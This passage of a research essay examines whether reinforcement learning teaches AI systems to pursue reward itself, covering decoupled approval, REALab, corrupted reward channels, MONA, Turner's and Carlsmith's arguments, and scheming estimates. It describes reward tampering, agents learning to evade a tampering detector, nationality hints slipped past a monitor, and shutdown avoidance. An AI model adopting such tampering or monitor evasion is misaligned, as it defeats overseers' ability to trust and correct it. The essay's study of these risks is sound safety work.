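The goals lower in the table survive more changes because they describe the reward by its role instead of its location. Similarly, when a manager leaves, an employee who wants to please that particular manager will have trouble, but an employee who wants to please whoever sets her pay will adapt to the new manager.

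The earlier proof covers all these changes because it holds for any value V that the update uses, however the designers calculate it. A new register, grader or formula changes V and therefore what the system does, but a capable system with the reward goal still gets the highest expected V in every environment. The proof would fail only if the update didn't depend on how well the behaviour scored.

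The outcome goal also survives some of these changes, as long as a real apricot remains one of the best ways to get a high V. None of the changes favors the outcome goal over the reward goal.

### What the variation achieves

Although these methods can't rule out the reward goal, they can change what a system with that goal does. In the example with two registers, it supplied apricots because tampering with both took too much effort. Traps can have the same effect. Suppose some opportunities to overwrite the register are traps in which an alarm cancels the reward, and the system can't recognise them. If a share p of the opportunities are traps, overwriting earns

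8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p

on average, which is less than the 7 for an apricot when p is more than 0.1. One trap in every nine opportunities is therefore enough.

Cold Takes likewise predicts that traps will make Alex less likely to cheat, even in some cases where it would have got away with it. But the appendices warn that Alex may know things about hardware that nobody at the company knows, and use them to find a security flaw. The designers couldn't have set a trap they didn't understand, so Alex can treat p as close to zero and exploit the flaw.

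Variation also means that a system with the reward goal needs to know more, because it earns −2 if it doesn't notice that the register has moved and overwrites the old one. If a system is often wrong about its own training, frequent changes could therefore favour the outcome goal, unless the system realises that it is uncertain and supplies an apricot to be safe.

Finally, a reward goal that survives this variation has to be fairly abstract, since "whatever the update uses" doesn't refer to any object the system can see. This may make the goal hard to learn, but it doesn't affect whether the goal fits the training data.

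### Does variety leave only reward in common?

The same variety might make an agent more likely to pursue the reward itself. Cold Takes describes an agent that learned to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow in training, and the agent later went for yellow objects instead of gems. If the gems had varied in colour, their most obvious common feature would have been their shape. But if designers vary the tasks, sensors, graders and registers, the most obvious common feature of the episodes may be the reward.

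Cotra's report describes training with this much variety. Alex first learns to predict data such as text and video, then to imitate what people do on computers. Finally, it learns by reinforcement on many tasks, including maths problems, games, programming, answering questions and giving business advice. The rewards come from people's judgements, game scores and automatic tests. Cotra's main point about the variety is that it makes Alex more capable, because a system can memorise tricks for a few tasks but needs a general understanding of the world to do well on a great many.

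Cotra comes closer to the worry about reward in the appendices, where she considers the hope that, with enough strange scenarios, the only thing left in common will be the behaviour the designers wanted. She replies that variety won't make Alex forget that people are training it, and will only change which strategy earns the most reward. She adds that simple habits such as "do something basically reasonable" work less well in unfamiliar situations, so the advantage of working out how to get the most reward in each episode grows with the number of such situations.

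This claim is about which way of thinking earns more reward. Cotra doesn't argue that reward is the only thing the episodes have in common, and she allows that Alex might have other aims and seek reward as a means to them.

Adding tasks doesn't by itself favor the goal of getting reward over the goal of doing what the instructions ask. Instructions to supply an apricot, win a chess game or fix a program differ, but "do what the instructions ask" covers them all. When the graders judge correctly and tampering doesn't increase reward, a system with this goal can earn as much reward as one with the reward goal. If the reward goal gains 11 extra points in the 1% of episodes with exploitable errors, its average advantage is 0.11 points per episode, whether there is one task or a thousand. Adding tasks does remove other goals, such as wanting apricots for their own sake, which doesn't help at chess.

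### Systems that receive their reward as an input

In OpenAI's teaching program, the policy never receives its reward as an input. Other systems observe their reward directly while training on changing tasks, so they are the clearest cases of varied training teaching a system to track reward.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network with memory on a series of tasks. At each step, the network received the current state, its last action, the resulting reward, and a flag for whether the episode had ended. It kept its memory across episodes of the same task and lost it when the task changed. Training maximised total reward over all episodes of a task. Because different tasks required different actions, the network had to use past rewards to identify the current task.

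The name refers to a fast reinforcement learning process produced by a slow one. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the slow process changes the network's weights once every few episodes, while the fast one runs in the network's memory and needs no weight changes.

One of the tests used slot machines, or "arms", that pay out with unknown probabilities. A player has to try several arms to find a good one, but earns less the longer it spends on bad ones. With ten arms and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average, a standard method based on the mathematically best solution 82.8, and the trained network 83.5. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did worse than the standard method, earning 438.9 against 463.7.

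Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a similar design in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed problems, then froze its weights, and it still learned which arm was better in new problems. When they removed the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance. They describe the same reward information as going in parallel to the network's input and to the procedure that changes its weights, so there are two copies of the reward.

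Designers could make the copies of the reward disagree by showing the network a 0 for every win and a 1 for every loss in some of the problems, with a light to mark those problems. The update still uses the real wins, so it favours a network that learns to prefer zeros when the light is on, which rules out a goal of seeing high numbers. Without the light, reversing the numbers in half the problems would make them useless, because either arm could equally well be the better one. If only a tenth of the problems were reversed, the network would still rely on the numbers and would pick the worse arm in most of the reversed problems.

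These networks use reward as evidence of what to do, but this doesn't show that they have the reward goal. A system that wanted apricots could also use rewards to find out where the apricots are. In the slot machine problems, the network can only choose an arm, so it can raise the recorded reward only by picking the arm that pays.

Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything similar without special training. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked a model to attempt a task repeatedly, each time showing it all its earlier answers with a number labelled "Reward". One task was to make 24 from four numbers. After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own estimates of how promising each step was, and a separate program checked the answers. Performance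 fell without the rewards, and the paper concludes that the model was maximising the reward.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by showing models false rewards. They reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts appeared best, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. On two sets of programming problems and a simulated science course, the model improved almost as much in each case as it did with the true rewards. In a further test, six models saw the same earlier attempts with different rewards attached. The true rewards gave a better result than both the random and the reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. The models didn't improve at all in 213 of the combinations.

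The count of 14 may slightly understate the effect, because it leaves out ties, and programs that pass every test will tie. But the same paper also found a small effect by another method. Showing a model its earlier attempts raised the share of answers that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding the true rewards raised the rate of repeating the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0% and lowered the rate of repeating the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. By the paper's estimate, a reward affects the chance of repeating an attempt about 14% as much as seeing the attempt does. The comparison that Song and colleagues emphasise is weaker evidence, because they removed the rewards and also told the model only to try something different each time.

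Training can improve how a language model uses its experience. Lin and colleagues trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The models had three attempts at each game, with a record of their earlier attempts. The researchers then tested them on two new games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A trained model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the new games and did much better than models given standard reinforcement training.

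This method resembles RL², but the games give the model a lot of information besides the reward. In Mastermind, the player sees how close each guess was, and walking through a maze shows where the walls are. The models may have learned to use these clues and made little use of the reward. Repeating the test with reversed rewards on the trained models would help show whether they rely on the clues or the reward.

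## Training that does not credit an action with the reward it causes

Premise 1, that the update favours behaviour that raises recorded reward, holds only while an action gets credit for the reward that follows it. Designers could break this link by never crediting an action with the recorded reward it produces. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this.

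### One action carried out, another judged

Decoupled approval replaces the usual reward with the opinion of an overseer, who says how good an action would be in a given situation. Her answer is supposed to cover everything the action is likely to lead to, so the update ignores the answers from later steps. Each step of training works like this:

1. The system observes its situation, draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
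2. It draws a second action b from the same policy, independently of a.
3. The overseer says how much she approves of b.
4. The update uses the recorded answer as the weight for b. The answer doesn't count for or against a.

If the overseer judged every action before the system carried it out, no action could tamper with its own score, but the system would have to wait for her each time. Decoupled approval achieves something similar without the wait, because whether tampering occurs does not depend on which action she is judging.

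Suppose the system in the apricot task can either supply a real apricot or press a hidden button that adds 12 to the number the overseer enters. She would give supplying the apricot a 7 and pressing the button a −2, since pressing it takes effort and leaves the plate empty.

| Action carried out | Action judged | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Apricot | 7 |
| Apricot | Button | −2 |
| Button | Apricot | 19 |
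| Button | Button | 10 |

Ordinary training judges the action the system took, so the button earns 10, the apricot earns 7, and the update favours the button. With decoupled approval, all four rows occur. If the system chooses each action half the time, the recorded answers average 13 for the apricot and 4 for the button. Pressing the button raises both averages by 6, so the gap stays at 9 points, as in the overseer's real opinions, and the update favours the apricot.

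The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let A(b) be the overseer's real opinion of b, and let c(a) be the corruption, meaning the amount that carrying out a adds to the recorded answer. The expected update is

E[(A(b) + c(a)) · ∇log π(b)] = E[A(b) · ∇log π(b)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(b)]

The last term splits into a product because the system draws a and b independently. Its second factor is zero:

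E[∇log π(b)] = Σ_b π(b) · ∇log π(b) = Σ_b ∇π(b) = ∇ Σ_b π(b) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every answer can't favour any action on average. The average update is therefore the one the system would have received from uncorrupted answers. In ordinary training, a and b are the same action, so the expectation doesn't factor and training favours actions with a large c(a).

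This result holds on average. Any single update may still contain a large corruption, so tampering adds noise to training even though it is not credited with the reward it causes.

### When the corruption depends on the question

The derivation assumes that the corruption is the same whichever action the overseer is judging. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

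Some violations do little harm. Suppose the system overwrites the register with a 10, as in the earlier examples, instead of adding 12. The corruption then depends on the question: it is 3 when the overseer's answer was 7 and 12 when it was −2. If the system does this in a share p of the steps, the gap in favour of the apricot shrinks from 9 to 9(1 − p). The update still points towards the apricot unless the system overwrites the register every time, in which case the answers carry no information.

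An action that raises only its own score does more damage. Suppose the system can hand the overseer a leaflet that argues for handing out leaflets. She would normally score this −2, but reading the leaflet adds 30 to her score for handing out leaflets on that step and changes nothing else. Her average score for leaflets is then −2 + 30p, where p is how often the system hands them out. This exceeds the apricot's 7 when p is above 0.3, so the update makes leaflets more common above that level and rarer below it. Ordinary training would favour leaflets from the first one, which would score 28. Uesato and colleagues likewise suggest that their guarantee might survive such "self-aggrandizing actions" as long as the system rarely tries them.

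Even when the assumption holds, drawing the two actions independently may not be enough. Uesato and colleagues also tested a version based on Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and blends every new answer into it. In their toy problem, the overseer's opinion is 1 for the good action and 0 for a tampering one, and tampering adds 10 to the recorded answer. Because the policy changes during training, there are periods when the system both tampers often and asks about tampering often, so more inflated answers go into the estimate for tampering. Their correction gives more weight to answers about actions that the system seldom asks about. The estimates favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 out of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 without it. This never happened when the overseer judged the action that the system had carried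 out.

### Decoupled approval in REALab

In REALab, a simulator built by Kumar and colleagues, all feedback passes through blocks that the agent can push or carry away. Uesato and colleagues used REALab for a task in which the agent gathers apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

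Kumar and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the correct one by more than 10. An agent can also knock a block by accident, and they know of no principled way to distinguish this from active tampering. They recommend comparing each method with a baseline, which here is an agent that received its true reward outside the simulated room and so gained nothing from moving the blocks.

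| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the accidental level. The table shows the policy gradient versions of both approval methods. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered it from 26% to 12%.

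However, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from having the agent learn from approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. Such an agent gains nothing by walking towards a register in order to tamper later, and in these experiments it tampered only when it came across a register while gathering apples. Decoupling removed the remaining incentive to tamper.

The approval agents also had an unusually good overseer. It was a neural network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, and it scored every possible action. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent will corrupt accurate approval, not whether people can provide it.

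The detector's failure suggests that the obvious alternative, punishing tampering whenever someone notices it, may teach an agent to tamper unnoticed. The detector fired in 98% of episodes for an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made less difference in a second REALab task, where the overseer network had learned to disapprove of tampering. Both policy gradient approval methods tampered in 1% of episodes. But in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large corruptions, decoupled approval always reached at least 80% of the overseer's performance, while approval of the action carried out did so in 35%.

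### The goal that fits instead

A system whose goal is a high recorded number will press the hidden button whenever it can. Always pressing it gives an average recorded answer of 10, compared with 7 for always supplying apricots. Yet decoupled approval moves any policy that mixes the two actions towards supplying apricots. The proof that the reward goal fits every environment relies on the assumption that training favours the highest average recorded reward, which is false for decoupled approval.

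Training can now count against the reward goal, but only in episodes where the system is able to tamper.

The goal of doing whatever the overseer would approve of most takes the place of the reward goal. A capable system with this goal chooses an action with the highest A(b), so the goal fits however the designers vary the environments. The outcome goal does equally well only where it leads to the action the overseer approves of most. If she mistakes easily supplied wax apricots for real ones, the outcome goal scores lower, as it did with the earlier grading errors.

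This kind of training leaves the overseer's errors in place and removes only some ways of exploiting them. The system can still exploit a mistake she already makes, but it can't earn credit by causing a new one, as long as its actions don't affect her opinion of those actions in particular. Current-reward-function optimisation gives a planning agent a similar limit.

Her task also becomes harder because she has to judge an action that the system may never carry out, so she can't wait and look at the plate. Uesato and colleagues point out that people would find it easier to judge an instruction such as "go to this place" than a command to one of a robot's motors. But such a large action gives the system more room to tamper within a single step.

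### Cross-checking the reward

The overseer's mistakes would matter less if the system could compare several reports. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove results about when this works. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees a reward that may be corrupt. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They measure regret in true reward, not observed reward.

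Their opening theorem shows that an agent can't succeed without some assumption about the corruption. Any world has a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same numbers. An agent that collects a true total of G over t steps in the original therefore collects t − G in the mirror world. If M and m are the highest and lowest true totals that any policy could collect in the original, the agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best policy) is M − G in the original and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, which is the worst possible policy's regret in either world, so in at least one of them the agent's regret is half of that or more.

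An agent can fail badly even when the corruption is limited. Suppose the reward could be corrupt in any of ten states but is corrupt in at most two, and the agent can move freely between all ten. Everitt and colleagues construct a family of such worlds in which an agent that maximises the displayed reward can have an average regret of 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the displayed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring every state, it settles in the one that seems best, but its observations can't rule out that the displayed reward there is corrupt and the true reward is close to zero.

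They trace the difficulty to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the robot receives a false maximum reward in the shower, it has no report from anywhere else to contradict it. Now suppose the robot can also get reports about the shower's reward while it is in other places, such as the kitchen and the hall. If at most q places give corrupt reports, the robot can find the true reward by majority vote among reports from more than 2q places, so with two corrupt places it needs five. A report from one place known to be safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions, an agent that uses the reports as evidence learns all the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero over time.

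The theorem requires the corruption to depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. A faulty microphone in the kitchen meets this condition, but an observer who can't tell wax from fruit doesn't, because she makes the same mistake wherever the robot asks her, and five matching reports will all be wrong. The model also assumes finitely many states, that the agent knows which one it is in, and that its actions don't change which places are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens without these assumptions.

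"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests optimising less hard when there is no second source of information. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose displayed reward exceeds some threshold, so it will probably avoid a corrupt state if there are many good ones. In the paper's grid-world test, one tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while the good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, ordinary Q-learning averaged a true reward of about 0.01 and the best quantilising agent averaged 0.77. With one good tile, the best quantilising agent averaged only 0.38.

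### Approving a step without seeing its results

A more recent method still uses the overseer's approval, but she judges the action that the system actually takes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each step only for its own immediate reward and for the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. She must make this estimate without seeing how the step turned out.

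Suppose overwriting the register takes two steps, unlocking a cabinet and then changing the number inside. Ordinary training credits the unlocking with the reward that follows from it. MONA credits it only with the overseer's opinion of unlocking the cabinet, which will be low unless she sees some use in it. She doesn't have to know that the cabinet contains the register.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, and in each one ordinary training taught the system to exploit its reward over several steps while MONA did not:

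- In a grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. The ordinary agent pushed one box in front of the camera and then scored with both.
- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training led it to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
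- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so in 70% of cases. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this.

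The language model experiments gave both methods exactly the same rewards, so the difference came from which steps received credit for them.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. They describe this scheme as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The system soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality without being told it. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden hint, correctly forecast a high score, and lead the overseer to approve a summary she would have rejected had she understood it.

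A system trained with MONA can also manipulate the reward for its current step. Farquhar and colleagues find that the system has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. If the cabinet is already open, the system can overwrite the number in one step, and MONA may reinforce that action. The REALab agent that learned from approval of its own actions was in a similar position when it came across a register. In the programming task, the model could write code that returns the expected answer for each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

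MONA can also reduce performance, because the system won't learn a good plan whose steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still use other means to detect and correct most exploitation of the reward.

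## Whether training produces a goal that always fits

The reward goal fits every training environment, but other goals can too. As long as the register is out of reach and the sensors are accurate, a system might supply apricots, and earn 7 per episode, because it wants apricots on plates, every sensor to report an apricot, reward, or its developers to keep using it until it can do something else.

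*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with the training rewards. The paper assumes that a trained agent learns some goal from this set, and proves that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. Premise 5 is the more specific claim that the agent may learn the reward goal. A goal's consistency with the training rewards can't establish this, so whether the premise holds depends on how training changes a network.

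### What reward reinforces

Alex Turner makes the best-known case against premise 5 in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He accepts that training favours behaviour that earns reward. But he argues that it does so by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not have involved reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably responding to the rubbish, with something like a rule for reaching towards any rubbish near the centre of its view. Pressing the button strengthens that rule. He proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since "reward" suggests something the robot would enjoy. The robot may later work out that the button causes the updates. If it then pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to do so again, but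 its training has given it no reason to want that.

Training could make reward the goal if thoughts about reward had led to the rewarded actions. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner sees no reason to expect such thoughts early in training. If the robot works in a blue room, training would also strengthen an early thought that tidying leads to blue walls, and he asks why anyone would consider one possibility more than the other.

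A simple model shows how much depends on what the network computes. Suppose its choice of whether to act depends on two internal signals. One, xₐ, is 1 if the action will put an apricot on the plate, and the other, xᵣ, is 1 if the action will earn reward. The log-odds of acting are

z = wₐxₐ + wᵣxᵣ

and the average update changes each weight w in proportion to

A · p(1 − p) · x

where A is how much more the action earns than doing nothing, p is the probability of acting, and x is the signal for that weight. If the network doesn't compute xᵣ, that signal is always 0 and wᵣ never changes, however much reward the system earns. If the network computes both signals from the start, the two weights grow equally. If it starts to compute xᵣ only when it already supplies apricots 99% of the time, p(1 − p) has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.01, so wᵣ grows about 25 times more slowly than wₐ did at first.

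### Selecting for whatever goes with reward

Turner disputes the claim that a process that selects for high reward must produce systems that want reward. He gives evolution as a counterexample, as Cohen's interviewers also did. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching one object, which is the only red thing in the environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. This supports the claim that the goals tie, but only until grading errors separate reward from the object.

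Turner also expects a system to protect the goals it already has. A robot that wants a tidy room can foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing buttons, which would leave the room untidy. He therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. The update can only reinforce what the robot tries, so refusing to press the button would protect its goal. The robot would have less protection against a grading error that it exploits by accident.

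Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, the resulting policy would travel there to take it. Turner says the conditions for these theorems don't hold in the real world, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

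In 2023 he added a note that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the environment. His argument therefore applies less to an agent that explicitly predicts reward and plans to maximise it. He also expects capable agents to place some value on reward, as some people seem to, but doesn't expect it to be their main motive.

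### Wanting something the system never observes

Ngo thinks the reward goal deserves attention because training reinforces policies for getting high reward, but he expects this goal to be hard to learn. A policy chooses its actions based on inputs such as text and video, which usually don't include the reward. He compares this to people, who find it easier to care about their children than about their genes.

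Christiano doubts that a system is much more likely to want things it observes than things that training selects for. He thinks the comparison with genes is misleading, because people evolved without knowing about genes, while a capable model will understand reward during training. He suggests a better comparison is between wanting children and wanting to leave a legacy after death. People want both, although nobody observes their own legacy. He also points out that some training methods teach the AI to predict reward. This is stronger evidence if the network that predicts reward also chooses the actions, which isn't true of every method.

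Another participant in their discussion emphasises that when a system chooses an action, the reward for it doesn't exist yet, but a gold coin or a finish line may already be in view. An update can easily strengthen a response to the coin. It can strengthen a response to expected reward only if the network was already using a prediction of reward to choose, which is the same condition as in the simple model.

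The participants also disagree about how much can be learned from people, who learn partly by reinforcement but mostly care about things in the world. Let H be the hypothesis that reinforcement learning usually produces agents that care about reward. Christiano argues that people might well care about the world even if H is true, since evolution could have selected a particular kind of learning and added other mechanisms. If the probability that people would care about the world given H is 0.8, the evidence from people can multiply the odds against H by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, and someone who began with even odds would still give H a probability of at least 44%. Another participant puts that probability at about 0.2, which allows a factor of up to 5 and could lower the probability of H from 50% to 17%.

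### What reward would mean after training

Ngo also objects that reward isn't a natural concept outside training, and that its meaning within training depends on the algorithm. He describes several versions of the goal that might lead a system to stop after interfering with its training. For example, a system that wants the highest possible proportion of the available reward might rewrite its training to count only one step, get a perfect score for that step, and do nothing more. Christiano replies that this system would still have seized control of its training, and that developers would train it not to. Different reward goals can therefore have different consequences, but this doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce one.

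Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses further ways such goals could differ. A model trained in 2023 might still want in 2024 to behave as the 2023 grading process would reward. It would have less reason to tamper with the 2024 process than a model that cares about whatever process is in use. Carlsmith thinks the goal tied to the 2023 process is less likely, because training in 2024 would change a model that kept following the old standard. But if training stops in 2023, both goals fit all of the model's training.

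Similarly, a system might care about the output of a real grading process or about what hypothetical graders would think. Interfering with the real process would serve only the first goal. Carlsmith considers all of this very uncertain and calls for experiments.

A system's behaviour after training may also depend on how it treats the possibility that training has ended. Redwood Research distinguishes a system that always acts as if it were in training from one whose desire for reward weakens as it becomes more confident that it isn't. The second system may lose reward by pursuing it less in a training episode that it mistakes for ordinary use. If it never makes that mistake in training, the update doesn't favour the first system over it.

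### How much other goals lose

Carlsmith agrees with Turner that training on reward doesn't by itself determine what goals a system ends up with. But he thinks it's natural to take goals close to reward especially seriously, because pursuing them leads to high reward, which isn't true of many other goals. For instance, developers can expose curiosity by putting a model in situations where following it earns no reward.

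This argument works less well against what Carlsmith calls a training saint, a system that wants the thing the designers reward. Suppose they reward an agent for collecting gold coins. An agent that wants any gold object will collect gold cupcakes instead when they are easier to get, and so lose reward. An agent that wants gold coins will ignore the cupcakes and earn as much reward as an agent that wants reward itself, provided nobody tampers with the reward process. Carlsmith admits that the boundary between the reward process and the thing it rewards can be unclear.

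Grading errors can make the training saint score worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) expect policies to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, all else equal. No goal correlates with reward more consistently than the reward goal. But all else may not be equal, since a goal that correlates less consistently could be easier to learn.

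Ngo and Christiano therefore disagree about how much pressure it takes to replace an easier goal. Ngo expects that, for a long time, many other changes will improve a policy more than replacing that goal would. Christiano accepts that a mixture of simpler habits and motives might score nearly as well as deliberately seeking reward, and finds this objection more persuasive than the claim that reward is hard to learn.

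Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, adds that training has a finite number of steps, so a rare difference in reward may never matter. The formula from the simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a system starts out supplying apricots half the time and learns to do so 99% of the time, with an advantage of 7 over doing nothing. In 1% of episodes, the sensors reject real apricots and accept wax ones, so using wax earns 11 more. If the system tries wax in 1% of those episodes at first, raising this to 50% takes

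7 / (0.01 × 11) ≈ 64

times as many episodes as learning to supply apricots did. Only the advantage and its frequency matter here, because p(1 − p) takes the same values on the way from 1% to 50% as on the way from 50% to 99%. Even then, the system may only have learned a habit of using wax when the sensors behave strangely.

### Goals that come before reward

By the time a system understands its training well enough to want reward, it may already want other things. Ngo distinguishes three possible results:

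- The system has some other long-term goal and seeks reward because this helps it reach that goal.
- It wants reward for its own sake, but only in the current episode.
- It wants reward for its own sake over the long term.

Ngo finds the first two plausible and doubts the third. He argues that a system's final goals should be fairly stable, so a system that discovers reward late will more easily adopt it as a means than as an end. Even if the system does come to want reward for its own sake, he doesn't think that goal extends naturally to longer periods.

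Carlsmith also warns against assuming too quickly that a model that wants reward in the current episode wants it for all time, since training applies direct pressure only over the episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* concludes that reinforcement learning favours systems that seek reward within the episode, and considers these the most likely kind. What a model learned before reinforcement learning might favour a longer-term goal, which could survive if reinforcement learning puts only weak pressure against it.

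A system that seeks reward as a means could be hard to tell apart from one with the reward goal. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for performing well in training to gain power later. Many goals could motivate scheming, which makes it easier for training to arrive at one of them. But a schemer has to keep reasoning about how reward serves its real goal and looking for chances to act on that goal, which may lower its score. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long, varied tasks.

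### Whether one simple goal has an advantage

In his essay for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen suggests why training might favour reward over other goals that fit. He calls systems "fitness-seekers" if they want reward, reinforcement, selection for deployment, or something close to these. A single goal of this kind applies to every task, so each task can strengthen it. Training methods that favour simpler networks might also favour one general goal over many specific ones.

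Mallen thinks a fitness-seeker also has an advantage over a schemer, because it doesn't need the extra reasoning that links reward to some later aim. If that reasoning never affects what the system does in training, it may fade away. He doesn't consider this decisive, because fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures of narrower motives can all score about equally well. Which one training produces therefore depends on what he calls "implicit priors", meaning whatever else makes one more likely than another.

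Turner makes a similar point in his essay. He grants that if a system is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the maze training strengthens thoughts about mazes. But he adds that this training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities.

Simplicity gives the goal of getting reward an advantage over a collection of narrow goals, but not necessarily over the goal of doing what the instructions ask. Suppose a network needs 20 bits to store what counts as success in each of 1,000 tasks, and 500 bits to represent the goal of getting reward. Storing a separate goal for each task would take 20,000 bits. The reward goal takes fewer only if the network can work out what earns reward from the situation, for example by reading the instructions. Otherwise, it also has to store what earns reward in each task, which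 takes the same 20,000 bits. A network with the goal of doing what the instructions ask can also read them instead of storing those bits.

The simplest goal may also not fit exactly. Some training methods limit how much a single update can change the probability of an action, and Mallen points out that very high rewards then have little extra effect. For example, a gamble might earn 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always earns 10. The gamble has the higher average reward, 15. But if the update counts any reward above 12 as 12, the gamble is worth only 6 on average, while the safe action is still worth 10. A system with the simple goal of high average reward would gamble and lose influence to one that played safe.

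### Models that have read about reward

The early robot in Turner's example has no concept of reward, but a language model usually has one before reinforcement learning begins, because the text it was pretrained on includes descriptions of reward functions, graders, software tests and AI systems that cheat. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed how this would change his argument. He has since withdrawn the claim that systems won't know about reward early enough, and now considers reward-seeking systems more likely. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce them spontaneously.

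Models can also apply some of this knowledge to themselves. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their questions about matters such as its own architecture and training. A model with such knowledge might reason about how its grader works, exploit a weakness, and earn a high reward. The update would then strengthen its tendency to reason about graders. Ngo and colleagues describe this as one route to "fixation on feedback mechanisms", in which a policy acquires a goal such as getting a high number in the supervisor's records. They note that this could in principle happen even with a perfect reward function, because successful tampering earns high reward whatever the function is meant to measure.

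A model can know about reward without using it to choose actions, though. In the simple model, the update strengthens wᵣ only if xᵣ is active when the system acts. The same text also teaches a model about honesty, instructions and what people want, and any of these concepts could guide its actions instead. Pretraining therefore removes a reason to think the reward goal can't arise early, but it also makes rival goals available early.

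Pretraining might also favour reward-seeking by teaching a model how AI systems are supposed to behave. Kokotajlo suggests that later training may fix the model in a role drawn from its pretraining text. If stories and research papers often describe AI systems that chase reward, a model could take on that motive because it fits the role. Reinforcement might then strengthen or remove that motive.

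### How likely forecasters think it is

Kokotajlo's document accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and concerns Agent-3, an imaginary AI that can do the work of a research engineer. He and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the figures in a column add up to more than 100%.

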